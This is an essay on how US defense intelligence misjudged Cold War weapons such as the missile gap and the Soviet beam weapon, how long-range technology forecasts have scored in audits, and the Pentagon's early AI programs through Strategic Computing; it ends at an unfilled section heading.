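In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence judged that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) calls this the greatest overestimate of the period.

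The first correction came from counting test flights. A panel of missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests between November 1958 and July 1959. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) recounts that there had been only 15 by August, and that the panel concluded the Soviets were not running a crash program. In February 1960 the agencies therefore lowered their projection for mid-1961 to between 140 and 200 launchers (US State Department, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*), but the true number in mid-1961 was four.

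This was a National Intelligence Estimate, a document in which the agencies state a joint view and dissenters add footnotes. Four successive estimates projected the number of Soviet launchers in mid-1963, when the actual number was 91:

| Date of estimate | Main projection for mid-1963 | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | no separate figure |
| August 1960 | 400 (CIA director's choice) | 700 | 200 |
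| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | about 250 | no separate figure |

For most of this period the agencies had good evidence of missile tests but almost none of missile bases. The Air Force thought American intelligence collection was missing the bases. In a footnote to the August 1960 estimate (the US State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*), the Army replied that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to overestimates.

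The Army was right, and CIA analysts had already worked out why. They asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles and concluded that a force of 500 might require as many as 500,000 construction workers. Suppose a program of that size had a 50 percent chance of going unnoticed, and a very small program had a 90 percent chance. An analyst who first thought the two equally likely, then searched and found nothing, should have lowered the probability of the large program to about 36 percent.

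Each service's estimate of the Soviet missile force matched its interests. A large force justified more American bombers and missiles, most of which belonged to the Air Force, while a small one helped the Army and Navy compete for the same money. The Army and Navy estimates were still the most accurate.

Argument alone did not settle the dispute. In early 1960 a working group from several agencies, including the Air Force, examined the suspected launch sites. According to a history released by the US Department of Defense, the group reported in April that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site. Yet the August estimate contained three competing forecasts, the highest three and a half times the lowest. By then the Soviets had shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two suspected bases, ending U-2 flights over Soviet territory.

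Later that month a Corona satellite returned the first usable satellite photographs of the Soviet Union. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told his American and British handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. Satellite photographs taken that June and July showed two ICBM complexes. In September the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the agencies' estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high. The Air Force still put the number at about 50.

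The same photographs confirmed that the Soviets had some 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, about as many as the agencies had estimated. Most of the launchers were within range of NATO targets in Europe, so the Soviet missile threat was real, but mostly for America's allies.

### The nuclear-powered bomber

On December 1, 1958, the trade magazine Aviation Week reported that the Soviet Union was flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber. The United States had been working on one since 1946, and the magazine's editor blamed American leaders for timidity and penny-pinching. Senator Dennis Chavez, who chaired the military appropriations subcommittee, promptly said that President Eisenhower could have all the money he wanted for a nuclear aircraft, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Atom-Powered Bomber*.

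Eisenhower answered nine days later that there was "absolutely no intelligence" to support the story. Garthoff (2016), in *Swallow and Caspian Sea*, a history of the episode by a former CIA officer, concludes that someone invented most of it to win support for the American program. The magazine's drawings showed a real prototype, but it had ordinary engines and had not yet flown. Ingenium's *Fakes that pay off* points out that General Electric, one of the program's main contractors, had given a briefing three weeks earlier with drawings that closely resembled the magazine's, but nobody has publicly identified the source of the leak. Aviation Week's own retrospective, *1958*, describes the report as an elaborate hoax that helped extend research funding for a few more years.

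The agencies never endorsed the magazine's claim, but the Air Force came close, stating in two 1958 estimates that a Soviet prototype "could now be undergoing flight tests". Garthoff counts Air Force dissents in eight of the eleven estimates that discussed the subject. He also finds that the estimates followed the fortunes of the American program more closely than what little anyone knew about the Soviet one. After President Kennedy canceled the American program in March 1961, American intelligence gradually lost interest in the Soviet program.

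Garthoff puts the cost of the American program at about $7 billion by 1961. That figure is probably in the dollars of a much later year, since Time's *Armed Forces* reported spending of about $100 million a year in 1958.

The Soviets did have a nuclear-powered bomber program, and a false alarm of their own had sped it up. In 1955 the US Air Force flew a bomber carrying a small reactor to test radiation shielding, and Soviet intelligence took the flight for a step toward a nuclear-powered bomber. In 1961 the Soviets flew a reactor on one of their own bombers. Neither country used its reactor to power the plane, and the Soviets then gave up, as the Americans had.

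### The particle beam at Semipalatinsk

Major General George Keegan, who headed Air Force intelligence until January 1977, believed that the Soviets were building a weapon that would destroy missile warheads with a beam of charged particles. He went public with this claim after he retired, and Aviation Week took up his case in May. Its editorial, Aviation Week (1977), warned of a device that could neutralize the entire American missile force.

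The evidence came from a secret site near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Central Asia. In *Article on Soviet Beam Weapons*, Robinson (1977) described a building 700 feet long, pieces of enormous steel spheres to be buried in granite, and large hydrogen flames. Keegan's supporters thought the spheres would capture energy from nuclear explosions to power the beam. Western visitors toured the site in 1992, and Pike, a defense analyst, later reported in *The Death-Beam Gap* that the Soviets had been testing nuclear rocket engines there. The building housed reactors, the spheres were tanks for liquid hydrogen, and the flames were rocket exhaust.

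Keegan's evidence fitted a nuclear rocket at least as well as a beam weapon, but Pike found no sign that anyone had proposed that explanation. The CIA and its physicists had suggested about 20 others, including a reactor test site. The skeptics were right that the site was not for a beam weapon, but they could not say what it was for.

They had good grounds. A panel of the Air Force's scientific advisers saw no way to control such a beam, and Keegan's theory could be right only if the Soviets had succeeded in seven separate areas of physics. If the successes were independent and each had a 70 percent chance, the chance of all seven would be about 8 percent. Daniel Graham, a former director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, objected that a conclusion based on a chain of worst-case assumptions is never right.

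President Carter and his defense secretary denied there had been a breakthrough. But Pike argues that the furor gave political impetus to a large expansion of American work on directed energy, including space-based lasers that later passed to the Strategic Defense Initiative.

### Vannevar Bush and the ballistic missile

Robinson's article came with a warning that compared the physicists who doubted Keegan to Vannevar Bush, the director of American military research in the Second World War. Bush was quoted as telling a Senate committee in December 1945 that a 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible." He had in fact said that such a rocket would be impossible for many years, but the magazine replaced part of his sentence with an ellipsis.

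Bush had good reasons to doubt the intercontinental rocket in 1945. The German V-2, the best rocket of the war, carried a one-ton warhead about 200 miles and often missed by several miles. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki weighed about five tons. An intercontinental rocket would have had to carry five times the V-2's load 15 times as far and then hit a city. The Army Air Forces canceled their main study of such a rocket in 1947, and Bush was still doubtful in his 1949 book *Modern Arms and Free Men*.

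Thermonuclear weapons undermined his argument in two ways. First, they made accuracy less important. The distance at which a bomb produces a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of its explosive power, so a one-megaton warhead, 50 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, does the same damage about 3.7 times as far away. Second, after the first thermonuclear test in November 1952, physicists began to expect versions light enough for a missile. For a given range and engine technology, a rocket's launch weight is roughly proportional to its payload, so halving the warhead's weight roughly halves the rocket's.

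Trevor Gardner, an Air Force official impatient with the pace of missile work, asked a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann to reassess the work. The Air Force had been requiring its planned Atlas missile to land within 1,500 feet of the target. In February 1954, the committee recommended loosening that to two to three nautical miles. This was 8 to 12 times looser, more than the cube-root rule alone would justify, so the old requirement must have been too strict for attacking cities even with fission bombs. The committee also expected the warhead to shrink from 3,000 pounds to about 1,500. Convair, the contractor, cut the missile's design from five engines to three and its weight from about 440,000 pounds to about 240,000.

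Bush's doubt was sound when he expressed it, but by 1953 the facts behind it had changed, and the Air Force still had the old accuracy requirement. The delay did little harm. The Soviets designed their first ICBM at an earlier stage of warhead technology, and it weighed about 500,000 pounds. It launched Sputnik, but it was so unwieldy that they deployed only a few, which is the main reason the missile gap never appeared. The smaller Atlas entered service in 1959.

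### The atomic bomb and biological weapons

In July 1948 Roswell Hillenkoetter, the director of central intelligence, told President Truman that the Soviets might conceivably have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 but that the most probable date was mid-1953. The Soviets tested one on August 29, 1949, months before the earliest date he had thought possible and almost four years before the one he had thought most probable. American analysts had based their estimates largely on a supposed Soviet shortage of uranium. They did not know how much uranium the Soviets had obtained from Eastern Europe, or how much Soviet spies had learned about the American design.

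The United States found out about the Soviet test quickly because it had not relied on the estimate. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, had pressed since 1947 for a system to detect foreign tests. On September 3, 1949, an Air Force plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on a paper filter, and a panel chaired by Bush that included Robert Oppenheimer confirmed that the dust came from a bomb. Truman announced the test on September 23. Three days earlier, CIA analysts who had not been told about the dust had repeated that mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

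The biological program stayed hidden far longer. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and soon afterward created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that developed such weapons. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a nearby military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some prominent Western scientists found that explanation plausible. The program employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments learned how large it was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989.

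Satellites were little help because a laboratory that makes weapons from anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines. AI presents some of the same difficulty because satellite images can show where a rival's data centers are but not what the models inside them can do.

### What corrected the errors

| Case | Who gained from the claim | Direction of the error | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
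| Soviet atomic bomb | No obvious beneficiary | Too late by almost four years | Radioactive dust, within weeks |
| Bomber gap | Air Force and bomber makers | Too high | U-2 photographs and later analysis |
| Missile gap | Air Force, and critics of Eisenhower | Too high | Test counts, then satellites and Penkovsky |
| Nuclear-powered bomber | Its American contractors and sponsors | False claim of flight tests | Eisenhower denied it nine days later; the US program lasted until 1961 |
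| Particle beam | Advocates of beam weapons | False claim of a breakthrough | Physicists rejected it by 1977; visitors identified the site in 1992 |
| Soviet biological weapons | The Soviet government, from its denials | Scale far too low | A defector, a decade after Sverdlovsk |
| American ballistic missile | Supporters of bombers | Doubt lasted too long | Lighter warheads and the 1954 review |

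Independent intelligence collection settled disputes faster than argument did when a camera or a filter could detect the thing in question. Months of argument in 1960 did not narrow the agencies' disagreement about Soviet missiles, but after a year of satellite photographs all of them except the Air Force roughly agreed.

However, experts often reasoned their way to the right answer before decisive evidence arrived. In June 1961, before the decisive photographs, the Army and Navy put the current Soviet force at "a few" launchers, while the main estimate was 50 to 100. Physicists rejected Keegan's claim of a Soviet beam weapon 15 years before anyone toured the site. They knew what a beam weapon would require, just as the CIA's analysts knew what 500 missiles would require, so both groups could check the evidence against those requirements. Nobody could do the same for the biological weapons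 program, because even a large one could look like ordinary medical research.

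## How official long-range technology forecasts have scored

The Cold War alarms were about weapons the Soviet Union already had or might soon deploy. Defense planners also have to guess which technologies will exist in 20 or 30 years, since a major weapon can take two decades to develop.

The US government has published long-range technology forecasts since at least 1937, when the National Resources Committee, a New Deal planning body, issued *Technological Trends and National Policy*. Near the end of the Second World War, General Henry Arnold of the Army Air Forces asked the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán what science could offer air power, and von Kármán's group produced *Toward New Horizons* in 1945. The Air Force conducted similar studies with Project Forecast in 1963–64 and *New World Vistas* in 1995. The Army commissioned *STAR 21* (1992) from a committee of the National Research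 Council, and the National Intelligence Council has issued a Global Trends report every few years since 1997.

All of these forecasts relied heavily on expert judgment. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces formal technology forecasting to the Delphi method, which RAND developed after World War II. In this method, experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of one another's answers, and then answer again.

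Few people have checked how long-range forecasts turned out. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reports that, as far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies he had seen ever tested their accuracy. Outside analysts have scored several large collections of forecasts, some of them official, and found success rates from 14 to 89 percent. Much of that range comes from differences in how they counted a success.

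### Did it happen on time?

Around 2011, the Pentagon's research and engineering office wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. It hired analysts at the Tauri Group, a consulting firm, who checked about 300 old technology forecasts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports the results.

A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length from the predicted year. For example, a 1972 forecast said that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. That forecast covered 28 years, so the allowed error would be about eight years. The concentration was only about 370 in 2000 but passed 380 around 2005, so the forecast would count as a success.

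Even with this allowance, most forecasts failed. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the success rates as 38 to 39 percent for forecasts of up to ten years and 14 percent for longer ones. Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of the forecasts, and only the forecasting method and time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Government forecasts succeeded about as often as others, but the analysts had to interpret them more before scoring them.

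The Tauri Group's second, larger study collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a random guess, and short-term forecasts again did better than long-term ones.

Open Philanthropy later paid the same team to study only forecasts of ten years or more, and to include subjects such as population and the economy. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and verified 435. About 35 percent succeeded under the 30 percent rule. The table covers the five methods with reasonably large samples and leaves out 12 forecasts whose dates were wrong by more than 23 years.

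| Method | Forecasts scored | Happened on time | Happened, on time or not | Average error in the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | 78 | 49% | 67% | 5.4 years |
| Extending a trend without numbers | 36 | 42% | 69% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 years |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% | 10.1 years |

Mullins concludes that every method beat an uninformed guess, which she puts at 21 percent, but her test does not support that conclusion for expert opinion. She tested only whether each method did significantly worse than guessing, and a method can pass that test without doing better than guessing. The other four methods in the table comfortably beat 21 percent. However, Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, does not find the random-guess benchmark convincing.

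The expert forecasts also came almost entirely from one document, a 1964 RAND study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, so their poor score may reflect that study more than experts in general. Fye and colleagues had found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting when, but experts came last on both counts in the later sample.

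Some of the 16 documents were official American forecasts. Two NASA reports from the 1970s did well, with 34 successes out of 65 forecasts. The *Global 2000 Report to the President*, which the Carter administration published in 1980, had 18 out of 49. It forecast a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, but the true figure was about 6.1 billion. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2015*, published in 2000, yielded only one forecast that the analysts could verify, and it failed. One forecast is too few to judge the council's accuracy, but it is a bad sign that a report written to help presidents look 15 years ahead contained so little that anyone could check.

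Unlike most forecasters, NASA could use its budget to make forecasts about its own programs come true. One 1975 forecast in the sample, for example, was that a system of relay satellites, which NASA itself was planning, would transmit data at gigabit rates by 2000. NASA's record is therefore a poor guide to how well it would predict a technology that other people are building.

### Military technology for 2020

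Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti wrote the most optimistic audit while they were chief scientist and director, respectively, of the US Army Research Laboratory. They searched for publications from the 1990s that predicted the military technology of 2020, and took 81 statements from five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defense analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the Army After Next project, and a novel by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer. Only Army After Next was an official forecast.

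Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Each statement had between four and ten graders, who worked independently and skipped subjects outside their expertise. When graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best. A technology scored 1 if, by 2020, anyone in a developed country had tested and qualified a complete system, offered one for sale, or put one into use, even experimentally.

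The average score was 0.76. Kott and Perconti point out that this is far higher than the 14 percent Fye's team found for long forecasts. But the two studies measured different things. A forecast made in 1996 for 2020 covers 24 years, so under Fye's rule the technology would have to arrive between about 2013 and 2027. If it arrived in 2005, Fye's team would count the forecast as a failure, while the Army's graders would give the forecast full marks.

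Some of the statements were also very easy to get right. One was that satellites and aircraft like JSTARS, an American radar plane, would track enemy forces, which JSTARS had already done in the 1991 Gulf War. Another was that multispectral sensors, which record several bands of light at once, would be available, but civilian satellites had carried them since 1972. The audit has no baseline, such as the score someone in 1996 would have earned by assuming that existing equipment would spread, so it's hard to know how much foresight a score of 0.76 represents.

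Comparing kinds of technology is more informative, because the same graders applied the same rule to all of them. The 38 statements about information technology (sensors, cyber and electronic warfare, command and control) averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Category scores ranged from 0.95 for sensors to 0.50 for weapons that fire at targets in direct view, which included airborne lasers and electromagnetic guns. A gap this large would appear by chance less than 1 percent of the time if half-true statements count as correct, and about 3.5 percent of the time if they don't.

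O'Hanlon's book is useful for judging skeptics because he also predicted what would not happen. He correctly expected tanks to be no lighter than in the 1990s, but he was badly wrong to expect that military networks would still be unable to distribute imagery on the battlefield. He underestimated a technology that was improving rapidly and measurably.

An earlier audit found the same pattern. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight technical experts rate each item on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?" About 45 percent of the items passed. The rate was about 80 percent in computing and communications and no higher than about half in any other field. The experts gave high marks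 to the pervasive use of computers in business and to satellite broadcasts direct to homes. They gave some of the lowest marks to human hibernation and to cheap, reasonably effective ground-based missile defense.

Kott and Perconti (2025) repeat the Army Research Laboratory's 2018 finding in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, a paper for the NATO Defense College. Without grading a new sample, they give the accuracy as "76% or better" and recommend long-term forecasting as a guide to research spending. A year later the same college published *Betting on blue*, in which Connable (2026) calls the evidence behind forecasts of land warfare inadequate. The two papers are compatible, because the 2018 graders asked only whether a predicted machine existed, and a ministry deciding what to buy also needs to know whether it will help win battles.

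### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Muehlhauser tried to measure how accurate long-range forecasts have been and concluded that he could learn very little from old ones. Many were too vague to score. For example, the RAND experts predicted in 1964 that a "central data storage facility with wide access for general or specialized information retrieval" would be in use between 1971 and 1991.

A lenient grader could read "wide access" as thousands of users and point to the word "specialized." Lexis, a database of legal documents on a central computer in Ohio, opened to lawyers in 1973. The forecast scores 1.

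A strict grader could score the forecast 0 by taking "wide access" to mean access for most of the public and requiring general information as well. Internet use didn't reach half of Americans until around 2000, nine years after the forecast expired, and the internet has no central storage facility.

Both readings are reasonable, and nothing in the forecast favors either. The same choice affects the score of a whole collection of forecasts. In the Army audit, 71 of the 81 statements scored exactly 0 or 1. Between 56 and 59 (about 70 percent) succeeded if only entirely true statements count, and 66 (81 percent) if half-true ones count too. Kott and Perconti also counted 72 (89 percent) that had pointed toward a promising line of research, whether or not the system existed yet. State of AI Report's *Predictions*, an annual forecast by AI investors who grade themselves, had a similar spread in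 2026. Of its 69 forecasts, 48 percent were right, or 57 percent with half credit for partial successes.

Most old forecasts also lack probabilities. If a forecaster thought each of 100 events had an even chance, 45 successes would be an excellent result. Kahn and Wiener seem to have been much more confident, writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the claims on their list. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) points out that they also printed a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. At the top of that range, odds of five to one in favor are a probability of 83 percent. The items on the main list were supposed to be even more likely, so Kahn and Wiener should have expected at least 83 of the 100 to come true.

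The Army audit, by contrast, removed the forecasters' caveats. If a source said that a technology might be available by 2020 provided research went well, Kott and Perconti changed this to a flat statement that it would be available by then. This let them grade the forecasts but made it impossible to learn whether the forecasters had been confident about the right things.

Survivorship also distorts the record. In 2014, newspapers celebrated a 1964 essay in which Isaac Asimov predicted what the world would be like 50 years later, but they don't look up the essays from 1964 that were wrong. Formal audits use more carefully chosen sources but still have to omit forecasts that can't be scored. The Army audit excluded a well-known 1992 assessment by Andrew Krepinevich because he gave no date for his predictions, though the auditors considered them prescient. The remaining sample overrepresents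 people who were willing to be specific, and they may be better or worse forecasters than the rest.

Forecasts can also change the events they describe. John Vanston, chairman of a forecasting consultancy, argues in *Better Forecasts* that the best forecasts often fail because decision makers act to prevent what they predict. Britain's wartime shelters and evacuations are an example. Vanston would rather judge a forecast by whether it improves decisions, and the National Academies likewise hold that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. This standard is reasonable, but a forecaster who cites it after every failure can never be judged wrong. A failed warning should count as a success only if one can name the action it prompted and explain how that action prevented the harm.

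The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking experts for probabilities on precise questions about politics and economics. Their accuracy declined toward chance on questions three to five years ahead, though Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than people's descriptions had led him to expect. When Tetlock published in 2005, very few of his ten-year questions had come due.

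### What the record implies for AGI

Forecasts of computing did better than average in all three audits that compared fields. Albright credits long-running trends of rising capability and falling cost, which were already visible in 1967. Some forecasts about AI have the same kind of support because they extend a measured trend, such as the trend in the computing power developers use to train their models. An official who dismisses those forecasts because technology forecasts usually fail is using the wrong reference class.

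AGI is harder to predict this way because there is no agreed measure of it. The RAND experts of 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, which might satisfy a lenient grader, but no machine in 2000 could do most of an ordinary office clerk's work. If someone predicts AGI by 2030 without naming the tests it must pass, graders will face the same dispute. The good record of computing forecasts therefore supports predictions about particular abilities much more than a date for AGI.

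AGI also won't necessarily come later than its advocates expect. In the sample Mullins studied, events came early about as often as late. The RAND experts' predictions that came true did so about six years early on average. These figures include only events that happened, so they don't measure how often a predicted technology never arrives, which is what many AGI skeptics expect. A planner who distrusts a forecast date should therefore allow for a wider range of dates on both sides of it.

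The audits measure how much of what forecasters wrote down came true, so they don't count failures to predict a technology, the mistake that would worry a defense ministry most. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their study and say that failing to foresee a technology is just as serious as predicting one that never comes. The National Academies warn that forecasters who rely only on historical data will put too much weight on gradual change. Extending a measured trend, the most accurate method in the table, is therefore a poor way to anticipate surprises.

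The list of 81 statements includes robot scouts, unmanned tanks, and weapons and sensors that recognize targets, but not machine learning or a computer that could write software or hold a conversation. By 2018, when Kott and Perconti published their audit, machine learning had transformed image recognition, and the Pentagon was using it to analyze drone video. The forecasters had predicted some of the uses of AI but not the method that made them practical, and this omission did not lower their score of 0.76.

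## The Pentagon's first bets on AI, 1958 to 1993

Many in the defense establishment shared the optimism of the RAND experts who in 1964 expected "high-IQ machines" by 2000. The armed services and intelligence agencies had been paying for AI research since the 1950s, and they made some of the boldest promises about it. When those promises failed, officials had a reason to distrust AI that came from experience rather than ignorance.

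### The perceptron

On July 7, 1958, the US Navy showed reporters a computer program that learned, after about 50 tries, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected later versions to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce and be conscious of their own existence. The Navy planned to spend about a year and $100,000 building a version that could read and write.

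The inventor, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, made similarly bold claims. Rosenblatt (1958) announced that there would soon be a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control." The machine he built had a grid of 400 light sensors and sorted simple images, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison*.

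A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. It adjusts the weights after each wrong output. In its simplest form it cannot learn even some very easy rules. For example, a perceptron with two inputs, each either on (1) or off (0), cannot learn to output yes only when exactly one is on. When both are off, the total is zero and the output must be no, so the threshold cannot be negative. When only one is on, the output must be yes, so each weight must exceed the threshold. The two weights together then exceed it too, so the perceptron wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on.

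Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved more general limits in 1969, and most funders lost interest. Adding layers of adjustable weights removes the problem, but researchers had no widely known way to train them until the 1980s. Today's language models are layered networks of this kind. An official in 1958 would have been right to dismiss the Navy's schedule but wrong to conclude that adjusting weights was a dead end.

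### Machine translation and the Lighthill report

American agencies also wanted computers to translate Soviet science. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated more than 60 Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. One of the project's leaders said machine translation in important fields might be a reality within three to five years.

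Ten years later, the director of the National Science Foundation asked for an independent review. The resulting Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) published *Language and Machines* in 1966. One of its members, the psychologist John Carroll, tested machine and human translations of the same Russian passages. Raters scored how intelligible each sentence was and how much of the original meaning it had lost, and the machine translations did worse on both. The committee found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human help, and that none was "in immediate prospect." Pangeanic's *ALPAC report*, an account by a translation company, adds that the committee thought human translation cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. That is plausible, since a clumsy translation slows down every reader.

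The National Academies' *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, a chapter of the report, puts government spending on machine translation and related subjects at about $20 million over ten years, more than the government spent on translation in one year. A working machine could have paid back that sum within a few years, so the spending alone doesn't prove the research was a bad bet. Carroll's test was better evidence that the existing methods did not work.

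Hutchins (1996) writes that the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years and made interest in the field almost shameful. Pangeanic notes that a few projects survived, including one at Wayne State University. The committee had judged only the technology's near-term prospects, but many readers concluded that machine translation was hopeless.

The underlying difficulty was that computers lacked knowledge of the world. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel illustrated this with the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a child who finds his toy box. A person knows that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. A programmer would have had to type in that fact and countless others like it.

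In 1973 Britain's civilian Science Research Council published a harsh review of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill. He argued that programs that solved small problems would fail on large ones because the number of possibilities explodes. A planning program with ten choices at each of 20 steps has 10^20 possible plans, and checking a million a second would take about three million years. A computer a thousand times faster could plan only three steps further in the same time. But if the program could narrow each step to the two choices worth considering, only about a million plans would remain, and checking them would take a second. Lighthill was right that faster computers alone would not solve this problem, but he underestimated how well machines might learn which choices to ignore. After his report, Britain cut its support for AI to a few universities.

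### Strategic Computing

American military funders had also become stricter. George Heilmeier, who took over the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in 1975, asked of every proposal how anyone would measure success and what the "mid-term exams" would be. AI researchers told him his job was to give good people money without asking questions, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding. He cut speech research sharply when it missed its targets.

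By 1983 AI was back in favor. Over the next ten years, DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on Strategic Computing, a program that aimed to produce machine intelligence by advancing chips, computer designs and AI software together. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund promising research and see what came of it. His boss, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would pay only for projects it could picture. The plan therefore promised a robot vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes how Clinton Kelly, a DARPA engineer, helped choose projects that would intrigue the services.

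Cooper also invoked a threat from Japan, which in 1981 had announced its Fifth Generation project, a government effort to build computers that could reason. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist whose work DARPA had long funded, warned Congress that Japan might take over AI as it had taken over other American technologies. Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and thought the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. But Cooper later admitted, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies." One congressional aide was so worried that he urged DARPA to spend substantially more than it had asked for. Japan's project ended in 1992 with working prototypes but no commercial success, which supported Cooper's private view.

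A DARPA-funded Defense Science Board study endorsed the program's military uses in December 1984. Two of its members dissented, and events later supported both. Robert Everett, who had helped build the country's air-defense computers, thought the military needed to understand its problems better before it bought more computing power. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's System/360, feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready. He instead recommended powerful microcomputers, which the market was already improving.

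| Project | Promised in 1983 | Produced |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | A 50-kilometer cross-country reconnaissance mission at up to 60 km/h | About 20 km/h on a test road; roughly walking pace off it |
| Pilot's associate | Help with navigation, tactics and aircraft systems as events unfolded | Prototypes in flight simulators, but none in a combat aircraft |
| Battle management | A 20,000-rule system that would assess enemy forces, propose strikes and write the plan | Narrower planning aids for the Pacific Fleet |

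The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) calls the vehicle the next major advance in driving outdoors without a human. But Roland and Shiman conclude that the program never achieved the promised machine intelligence, and its managers eventually replaced that goal with "high performance computing."

### Why expert systems and machine vision failed

All three projects depended on expert systems, programs that copy a specialist's reasoning. Programmers interview the specialist and write what they learn as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, draw this conclusion." Another part of the program applies the rules to each new case. Expert systems worked well when the programmers could list everything that mattered. Digital Equipment Corporation used one to choose the parts for each computer it sold, and estimated that the system saved $40 million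 a year.

No one can list in advance everything that might happen on a battlefield. An expert system has no rule for a situation its programmers did not foresee, and it may apply the wrong rule without detecting the error. People also know many things they can't put into words, which makes that knowledge hard to write as rules. Writing rules was also slow. MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, took 20 person-years to produce 475 rules. DARPA wanted systems with 30,000, which would have taken more than 1,200 person-years at that rate. New rules can also conflict with old ones.

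DARPA hoped to save labor with a general-purpose expert system that users could fill with their own knowledge. It hired two start-ups with close ties to Feigenbaum, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build one, but neither delivered it. Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, had already argued that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for one narrow purpose, and that AI had found no general principle by which a machine could organize its own knowledge. He therefore expected little from this approach, and he declined to support either company's system beyond its existing contract.

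The land vehicle's cameras had a similar problem. The vehicle's software found the road largely by color, since pavement looked bluer than the dirt beside it. Shadows, mud, wet patches and the changing angle of the sun altered the colors. Engineers could adjust the program for one afternoon's light and find that it failed the next morning. Comparing two camera images to measure distance might have helped, but it took too much computation. The plan estimated that vision would require 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, at least 250 times the 30 to 40 million that existing machines managed. Even with faster computers, the software would still have needed a way to determine which color differences to ignore.

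Speech recognition improved much more during the same program. Researchers statistically estimated from recordings which sounds and words were likely to follow one another, instead of writing every rule by hand. DARPA also had competing teams run their programs on the same test recordings, so officials could compare error rates from year to year. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University trained a small neural network to steer a van by watching a person drive. Both successes relied on learning from examples, as the perceptron had.

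### DART and the claim that it repaid everything

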